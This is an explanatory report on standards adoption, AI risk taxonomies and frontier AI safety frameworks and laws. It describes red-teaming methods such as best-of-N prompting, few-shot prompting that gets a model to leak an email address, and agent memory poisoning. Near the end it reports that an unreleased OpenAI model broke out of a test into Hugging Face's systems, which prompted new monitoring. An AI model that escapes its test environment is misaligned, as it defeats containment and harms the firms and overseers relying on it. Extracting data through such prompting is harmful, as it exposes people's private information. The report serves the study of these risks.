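The engineer Einar Stefferud called OSI "installed base hostile", meaning that it ignored the networks people already had. Web browsers, by contrast, skip any part of a page they do not understand, so designers could add features without breaking older software.

Egyedi (2000), in *‘Tension between Standardisation and Flexibility’ Revisited*, argues that hostility to OSI has confused this debate. She separates three things that writers on OSI and TCP/IP tend to mix up: the market, what the standards do technically, and how committees make them. She also says that flexible solutions had little effect on how either network developed, and asks whether flexibility is desirable.

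Her separation of the three is useful, because OSI's slow procedures are weak evidence of whether its layers were well drawn. The charge of hostility is less fair to Hanseth and colleagues, who praise the model. Later history supports her on flexibility. By 1995, changing the Internet Protocol already meant revising at least 27 of the 51 full Internet standards, and its replacement spread very slowly. TCP/IP remained dominant although its core had become very hard to change, an extreme form of the path dependency that economists describe.

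Egyedi and Verwater-Lukszo's *Which standards’ characteristics increase system flexibility?* compares OSI and the Internet with S88, a 1995 reference model for factories that make products in batches. S88 divides a recipe into levels of increasing detail, from the whole procedure ("make PVC") down to the smallest steps, such as "add catalyst". A factory chooses the level at which to connect the recipe to its machines. Connecting at the smallest steps gives the most freedom to change products, but staff must then write out every recipe in full. A factory can also skip the parts of S88 it does not need.

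Egyedi and Verwater-Lukszo conclude that abstraction and simplicity both help, and that OSI had the first and the Internet the second. The OSI model was abstract, but its protocols had too many options for products to work together reliably. The Internet's protocols were specific and had few options, so products did work together, and people could build new services on top of them. This explains why OSI's names lasted and its protocols did not better than flexibility alone does, because a vocabulary for many kinds of network needs to be abstract, while machines that exchange data need exact rules with few choices. Egyedi and Verwater-Lukszo admit that they cannot yet state necessary and sufficient conditions.

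### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen rows are few for comparing seven causes, and the rows are not all independent. Two describe the Orange Book, two describe cloud documents from the same agency, and two describe driving scales that competed directly with each other. The causes also tend to occur together. ATT&CK, for example, is free, current and useful from the first day, so we cannot tell from its success which of these mattered most.

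Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone who fills in the column on early usefulness already knows which frameworks people adopted, and can easily find a benefit in those that succeeded. Forecasts made at the time are a partial check. Zimmermann's survey passes this check, but the National Research Council's prediction that the world would buy OSI products does not, and the council also thought OSI was useful.

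The selection is also skewed because writers discuss frameworks that succeeded or failed conspicuously and rarely mention those that went unnoticed. RM-ODP is in the table only because ISO and a few research groups kept working on it. Successful frameworks can be overlooked too. Bowker and Star observe that "good, usable systems disappear" from view because people stop noticing them. Someone who logs in with a separate password is unlikely to think of the Orange Book, so counts of citations or mentions may miss some of its influence.

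Hanseth and Lyytinen (2004) reach a similar answer in a similar way in *Theorizing about the Design of Information Infrastructures*. They compare the Internet with a failed network for Norwegian health care, and recommend immediate usefulness, simplicity, use of the installed base and division into modules. Their agreement with Thaler and Aboba is weaker support than it looks, because both rely heavily on the Internet. Hanseth and Lyytinen concede that problems of sampling, measurement and history rule out a controlled test of such theories.

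A better test would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every reference model ISO published in the 1980s and 1990s, and check what became of each.

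## Which AI risk taxonomies are in use, and for what?

No taxonomy of AI risks has become standard. Researchers have counted at least 74 general taxonomies, and those visibly in use each serve a particular kind of work. The hazard list from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has most clearly influenced products, because developers have built filters and tests from its categories. MIT's AI Risk Repository covers far more risks, but its known users are mostly other researchers. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the risk list in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies' capability thresholds also name risks, but they mainly guide what developers do about them.

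### How MIT collected 74 taxonomies

To compile *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched databases of journal articles and preprints in April 2024, then followed citations and asked experts, finding 17,288 documents in all. Screening software used the reviewers' decisions to show them the likeliest candidates first, so they could stop after 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43 that proposed a classification of AI risks.

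Experts and website users kept suggesting documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025, bringing the total to 74. The number of separate risks grew from about 770 to 1,725 over the same period. More taxonomies exist, since the team excluded any that were not in English or covered only one industry or type of risk.

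Slattery and colleagues copied each risk in its source's wording, so the database keeps the differences between sources. In one source "privacy" means that a model might leak personal data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. Two sources that describe the same danger in different words produce two entries. To make the entries comparable, the team sorted them with two taxonomies of its own.

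The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of these three categories has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy groups risks by kind of harm into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues built both by taking an existing taxonomy, trying to sort the collected risks with it, and changing it where risks did not fit. They based the domains on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas, and added a seventh for failures and limitations of AI systems themselves.

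The 74 source documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7 per cent mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems. An organisation that adopts any one of these documents will probably miss risks it cares about, which gives it a reason to write its own.

Usually one person classified each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the repository's risks into the seven domains and matched the MIT team's choices 83 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one entry describes AI-generated content that spreads false information, bias and private data, which the MIT team filed under discrimination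 and toxicity and GPT-4o filed under misinformation.

Other research projects have adopted the MIT categories. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI systems caused harm or failed, uses them to label its incidents. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) work at IBM, which has its own taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas, but in *LITMUS* they chose the MIT categories to test a system that looks for published evidence of which risks apply to a planned use of AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also uses the categories to connect its collections of incidents, laws and safeguards on a prototype website.

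Developers seldom follow any taxonomy when they describe the risks of their own models. In July 2024 Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. The MIT repository came out a month later, so these figures don't show that developers rejected it.

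### Hazard lists for benchmarks and filters

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide almost instantly whether to show an answer. The MLCommons list is more useful for this than a database of 1,725 risks because it has only 12 categories, each describing a kind of response that a model should not give. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. For example, "Indiscriminate weapons" covers responses that help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "Specialized advice" covers unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law.

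Developers can build these categories directly into software. Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe and gives the MLCommons category of anything unsafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues used the same 12 categories to test Arabic language models. Their 8,270 harmful prompts each come in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, for a total of 49,620 versions. Sorting the results by category showed that a model's overall score could hide a decline in one kind of safety when the prompts switched to a regional variety.

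Adoption is still incomplete, and Abdelnasser and colleagues report that several organisations keep their own definitions. Qwen3Guard, one of the filters they tested, has its own harm categories and a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Anyone comparing it with Llama Guard must first decide how to count the controversial answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider problem of duplicated safety tools that often don't work together. It particularly affects developers who use open models, because they have to add filters themselves.

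### Attack lists for security teams

Security specialists need to know how someone might attack an AI system, which the MLCommons list doesn't cover. MITRE's ATLAS applies the approach of its ATT&CK catalogue to attacks on AI. OWASP, known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, publishes a similar list for applications built on language models. In December 2025 it added a top ten for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. That list includes tool misuse and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on.

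Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, report that AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, matches its requirements to both ATLAS and OWASP. The evidence of use is stronger for ATT&CK, because security products attach its numbers to individual alerts. Alternatives already exist, including IBM's Atlas, which has a category for agent risks, and a profile of those risks published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

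### Taxonomies drawn from laws and incidents

Compliance staff need a taxonomy that links each risk to a rule. AIR 2024 contains 314 types of risk, which its researchers extracted from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. They also produced AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests for models that follows the taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Eticas, include AIR 2024 in their comparisons but think 314 types make classification laborious. AIR 2024 is useful as an index to its sources but can't replace them, because a company still has to enforce its own policy and obey each law as written.

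Incident databases start from events that have already happened. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) survey the best-known ones in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* and find that most have their own taxonomies. The AIAAIC repository categorizes more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage by sector, technology, purpose and impact. The AI Vulnerability Database sorts problems into security, ethics and performance.

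The AI Incident Database has used at least two taxonomies besides MIT's. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates actual harm from harm that could reasonably have happened. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically.

Labels also depend on who or what assigns them. An automatic process assigned the AI Incident Database's MIT labels, using an older version of the taxonomy with 23 subdomains. Under those labels, 283 of the 988 labelled incidents (29 per cent) fall under malicious actors and misuse. Rao and colleagues, who classified 869 incidents with GPT-4o, put about 22 per cent there. The same taxonomy therefore gives two different answers about how much AI harm is deliberate, though newer incidents may explain part of the gap.

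### Vocabularies that software can read

Most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text or tables in research papers. Golpayegani and colleagues built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a machine-readable set of terms, and links between them, for describing an AI system, its purpose and its risks. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), lists terms from the EU AI Act and ISO standards. A company could use both to keep the records that the Act requires for high-risk systems in a form that a regulator's software can search.

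The Act changed while they worked, and AIRO went through seven versions of the text between 2021 and 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues then merged AIRO and VAIR into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, so their terms gained its existing users. A community group of the web standards body W3C already maintained that vocabulary. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, for example, match their own taxonomy to it and have adopted its technical format. Other researchers have published separate vocabularies of this kind for AI ethics, bias and explanations of AI decisions.

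### Classifying one campaign video

In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, released an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) reports that the video turned Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality into a sermon he never gave. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes Talarico's reply to such ads, in which he denied supporting sex change surgery for children.

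The table shows the closest category for the video in each of several taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | Closest category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, domains | 4.1, disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 4.3, on fraud and targeted manipulation, partly fits too |
| MIT, causes | Human, intentional, after deployment | None |
| MLCommons | Defamation | No category for misleading voters |
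| Eticas | Security and misuse: harmful misuse | Broad enough for almost any deliberate harm |
| OWASP, agents | None | Nobody attacked an AI agent |
| GMF | Goal and technology | The software worked as its users wanted, so there is no obvious failure to record |

MIT's subdomain 4.1 covers large-scale disinformation that aims to manipulate politics, and one video may not be large-scale. Subdomain 4.3 covers the use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, and its examples include humiliating imagery. The MIT team puts each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so a coder has to choose one. Subdomain 4.1 seems better. As a precedent, Rao and colleagues treat a deepfake of Congressman Rob Wittman, which falsely showed him endorsing military support for a Taiwanese party, as political disinformation. The choice affects the totals, which in the AI Incident Database are only 84 incidents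 for 4.1 and 193 for 4.3.

MIT's subdomain for false information covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, so it excludes the video, even though many people would call it misinformation. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry voters will begin to doubt genuine footage. The title of MIT's subdomain 3.2 suits this worry because it includes "loss of consensus reality", but the definition concerns personalised misinformation that shows people only what they already believe, which doesn't describe an ad aimed at a whole state.

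The MLCommons definition of defamation requires a response to be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Talarico never gave the sermon, so the video is false as a record of what he said. It is harder to classify as a description of his views, since his supporters and opponents would disagree about how much it exaggerates. The definition also covers only the injury to Talarico. A text filter might miss the video if the campaign added his face and voice with other software, because the script alone would not be defamatory.

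This sort of disagreement also occurs outside politics. Tirupathi and colleagues had three experts check 50 of their system's judgements about risks and evidence, and on average any two of the experts agreed 72 per cent of the time. The researchers think two equally well-informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies to a particular use of AI, because the answer depends partly on which harms each expert considers important.

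### Safeguards and the meaning of "risk management"

Lists of safeguards have similar problems. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safeguards from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorted all but 16 into 23 groups. The 16 left out included "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", which are hard to turn into specific actions. Two documents, one from NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the safeguards, so the size of each group depends partly on how finely those two documents divide their advice.

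All 13 documents refer to risk management, and 125 of the safeguards fall under it, but the documents differ on what it includes. Those that define it usually mention identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some add the organisation's rules and procedures, and others add monitoring a system after release. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report that they manage AI risks when only one checks its systems after release. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 26 per cent of AI experts answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey.

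The term "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is used just as loosely. Saeri and colleagues found that it can refer to different people, methods and threats.

### Does a taxonomy lead to a measurement?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that almost all AI risk taxonomies only list risks. An auditor still has to choose a test for each risk, turn the result into a number and decide how bad that number is. Their paper works through these steps for leaks of personal information.

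In the example, a model receives someone's email address during a conversation, and a tester then tries to make the model reveal it. The tester first asks directly, then shows the model one example of an address being given away, and finally three. The rates at which the model reveals the address come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and describe a 2023 version of GPT-4. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5.

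| Examples shown to the model | Trials in which it revealed the address | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The worst result determines the grade, which here is E, the lowest. The three separate rates are more useful to a company choosing a model than their average, 45 per cent, because they show that this model refuses a plain request but complies after slight manipulation.

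The severity thresholds depend on judgement. Revealing an address from the conversation reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60 per cent, but repeating personal data from the model's training reaches it at 30 per cent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the stricter threshold by arguing that a user who types in an address has some awareness of the exposure, while nobody in the conversation knows what the training data contained. They describe their thresholds as a first attempt, and another auditor could defend different ones.

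This is good evidence that a taxonomy can lead to a measurement, but Eticas, which sells audits, has published every step for only one risk and keeps its other thresholds private. It has tried the full procedure in only two of its taxonomy's ten categories, privacy and bias.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' criticism of other taxonomies is too broad. They acknowledge AIR-Bench as a real step towards measurement, but their comparison of 18 frameworks omits MLCommons, whose categories developers already use to test models. These categories are easy to test because each one describes a model's response. MIT's taxonomy, by contrast, includes "governance failure" and "power centralization", which no test of a model could measure. The criticism is fairer for audits of a whole system in use, where staff and procedures matter as well as the model's answers.

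### What crosswalks can repair

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. Matching every pair of the 74 taxonomies would take 2,701 crosswalks, but matching each taxonomy to one shared list would take only 74. A shared definition of the network service saved OSI's committees work in the same way.

Eticas's crosswalk covers 18 frameworks and rates each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The risk of leaking personal information has a match in seven of them, so a company could test for it once and use the result in seven sets of reports. A crosswalk can also expose gaps. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI and found that the taxonomy covered seven directly and four in part. It had no real counterpart for the remaining area, intellectual property, and they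 reported the gap instead of forcing a weak match.

Matching categories by hand leaves room for mistakes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues rate their category for leaks of personal information as an exact match for MIT's privacy subdomain, but that subdomain also covers private facts that a system infers without a leak. They record no match between their agent category and the MIT taxonomy, although MIT has a subdomain for risks from interacting agents and both descriptions mention cascading failures. Matches also go out of date. Eticas has already renamed and widened its category for personal information, and its staff expect to revise the crosswalk as other frameworks change.

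Frameworks that sort risks differently are harder to match. François and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that sort risks by subject, by who or what caused them, and by who suffers the consequences. China's national AI safety framework sorts risks by where they originate, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues could match it only to their broadest categories.

Some frameworks set requirements for organisations instead of listing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, requires a company to assess the impact of its systems. A company can complete that assessment and still run a system that treats protected groups worse than others, which is one of the risks in Eticas's taxonomy. Certification is therefore poor evidence that a company's systems don't discriminate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list ten matches for the discrimination risk across eight frameworks and rate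 none as exact.

A crosswalk also can't supply information that the original label left out. Suppose a company has filed two cases under MLCommons' defamation category, the Talarico video and a chatbot that mistakenly invented a criminal record for a real person. MIT's taxonomy separates deliberate falsehoods from inadvertent ones, so the video belongs in subdomain 4.1 and the chatbot's error in 3.1. The crosswalk can only list both subdomains as possible matches for defamation, so someone has to reread both cases to sort them.

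## Which AI safety frameworks are in force, and who requires them?

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that sets out which AI capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. At least twelve companies have published one. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union expects much the same of companies with the most capable models. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. No American federal law requires a framework. Even where a law requires one, the company sets its own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have.

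### Threshold, test and safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its first threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. To check whether a model has reached such a threshold, testers may question it, have it plan laboratory work, or compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only a search engine.

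Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards for models past the threshold. Filters block dangerous requests, though trusted users such as researchers can apply for exemptions. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around the filters. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without filters.

The test is the hardest part to get right, because a tester who fails to make a model do something has not proved that it can't. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as "best-of-N", in which the tester asks many times and counts the best answer. Suppose a model gets a dangerous step right in one attempt out of ten. A tester who asks once will usually see it fail, but the chance of at least one success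 in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An attacker can make hundreds of attempts, so a single-attempt test can place a model below a threshold that it has in fact crossed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It found that they share elements such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights, and conditions for halting a release. The comparison uses older versions of some policies, including Anthropic's from May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the part about halting.

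### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

American laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below. At level 1, staff handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised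 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) were an imperfect analogy to biosafety levels from the start. Biologists rank organisms by danger using risk groups, and describe laboratory precautions using biosafety levels. Anthropic's first policy used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. The second version used it only for safeguards and called the triggers for stronger safeguards "capability thresholds", which is closer to what biologists do.

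Biologists also know which organism they are handling, whereas Anthropic had to write levels for models nobody had built. It originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be expert in biology and poor at AI research, so a single level would misdescribe one of those abilities. The Orange Book's classes had a related fault, because each one tied security features to a fixed amount of checking.

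| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Levels for models and safeguards; promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASLs describe safeguards only; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
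| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; company plans separate from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Two revisions of the threshold for automated AI research; more power for an oversight trust to call in outside reviewers |

The most important change is Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The last version before it (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally".

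Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument, but any developer can use it, and a promise that lapses when a rival presses ahead gives the public little assurance. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

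The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its own highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to matching such a model can make a strong case for its models' safety, but Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Both cases depend on knowing about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information. It now uses its AI Safety Levels only as names for the safeguards it already has. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to ask developers for a convincing argument that the risk is low.

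### The three frameworks side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The table compares how each company defines the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

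| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Trigger | Capability threshold | Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
| First way to reach it | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | A research agent better than any human scientist | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost (wording of version 3.0) |
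| Second way to reach it | Progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI (version 3.0) |
| Consequence | Extra security research, logs of all critical development work, public reports | Safeguards during development | Plans to reduce the risk |

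Anthropic explains what doubling means with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81

If OpenAI's fivefold pace lasted a year, the same baseline would give 9⁵, or about 59,000. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI research, called High, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind gives no figure. Two companies with identical models could therefore truthfully give different reports, one that it had crossed its threshold for automated research and the other that it had not.

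They agree more on which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, published a paper on risk taxonomy and thresholds in 2025. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists that paper's areas of consensus: weapons threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The next table matches the companies' thresholds to the four systemic risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Chin also lists.

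| Risk in the EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological only | Chemical and biological; studies the others without a threshold | All four |
| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | AI self-improvement | Misalignment and AI research, merged in 2026 |
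| Cyber offence | No threshold of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

Safety frameworks can add or drop a risk category within months, as harmful manipulation shows. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk and preferred to handle it through its terms of use and by watching for abuse. The EU's code, published three months later, names manipulation, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it in September.

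### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a threshold affecting what a company did. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the unfinished model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. At about the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

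Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, after the breach, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

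On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

A fifth more computing is a real burden, so this is good evidence that a framework can change how a company builds its models. It is weaker evidence that the threshold alone caused the change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach and the Astra tests as joint reasons for the new safeguards, and a company whose model had just attacked another firm might have acted without any framework. OpenAI also decided for itself, 27 days after its first warning, that the protections were good enough.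 In August it had announced that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer suited the models it was building.

### Who requires what in December 2026

GovAI considers the company frameworks a foundation for the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU. Legislators required other developers to have the kind of document that some already had.

| Rule | Status | Must a developer have a framework? | Who sets the thresholds? |
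|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, if it signs the code's safety chapter; others must show compliance another way | The developer, for four named risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if large | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, if large | The developer |
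| Bills before the US Congress | Not passed | Not yet | A federal regulator could block models |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | No | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certificates | No | The organisation |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No | Nobody |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Under its safety chapter, signatories must write a framework that defines levels of risk and says which level they would not accept. They must also report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

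California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the Act defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

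New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows, and the act sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals for federal law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would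 go further than California by letting officials reject a developer's judgement, not only check that it had followed its own rules.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed similar legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for it to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, resident outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole field. Anthropic already has resident evaluators, so it would gain commercially from a law that obliged its competitors to accept them too, though that is no reason to think the proposal is wrong.

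### The voluntary standards

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 sets out a process for any organisation that uses AI, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Chin observes that it describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing types of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets out a process, and auditors certify organisations against it. A bank could use either document for a program that screens loan applications. Neither specifies a capability at which a developer should stop.

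Both can still gain legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but it doesn't require them to follow those standards. A reference in federal law gave NIST's definition of cloud computing much more force, because it fixed the term's legal meaning.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Since each signatory decides when testing is appropriate, it would be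 hard to show that one had broken its promise to test.

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed combining AI companies' safety frameworks with ISO-style standards. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* reports that they compared the frameworks with ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The ISO standards provide defined roles, records that outsiders can trace, and a repeating cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. The company frameworks set thresholds, and under the proposal, a model that crossed one would automatically trigger this cycle, with a formal review, written records and a plan to reduce the risk.

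For a model like Astra, that would mean a review in a form that insurers and regulators already know how to read and could compare with another company's. But ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guidance, so auditors can't certify compliance with them as they can with ISO/IEC 42001. The cycle also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, which is what the companies disagree about. One of the triggers in the PYMNTS report, "unexpected reasoning ability", would also need a much tighter definition before two auditors could agree that it had occurred.

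### What is known about compliance

Most of the evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks comes from the companies. Anthropic's 2024 review found four lapses in its first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked the basic techniques mentioned earlier, and one set was not designed to leave the promised safety margin. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then lengthened the interval between tests and removed the fixed margin from the policy, so two of the lapses would no longer be violations. The current policy promises a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

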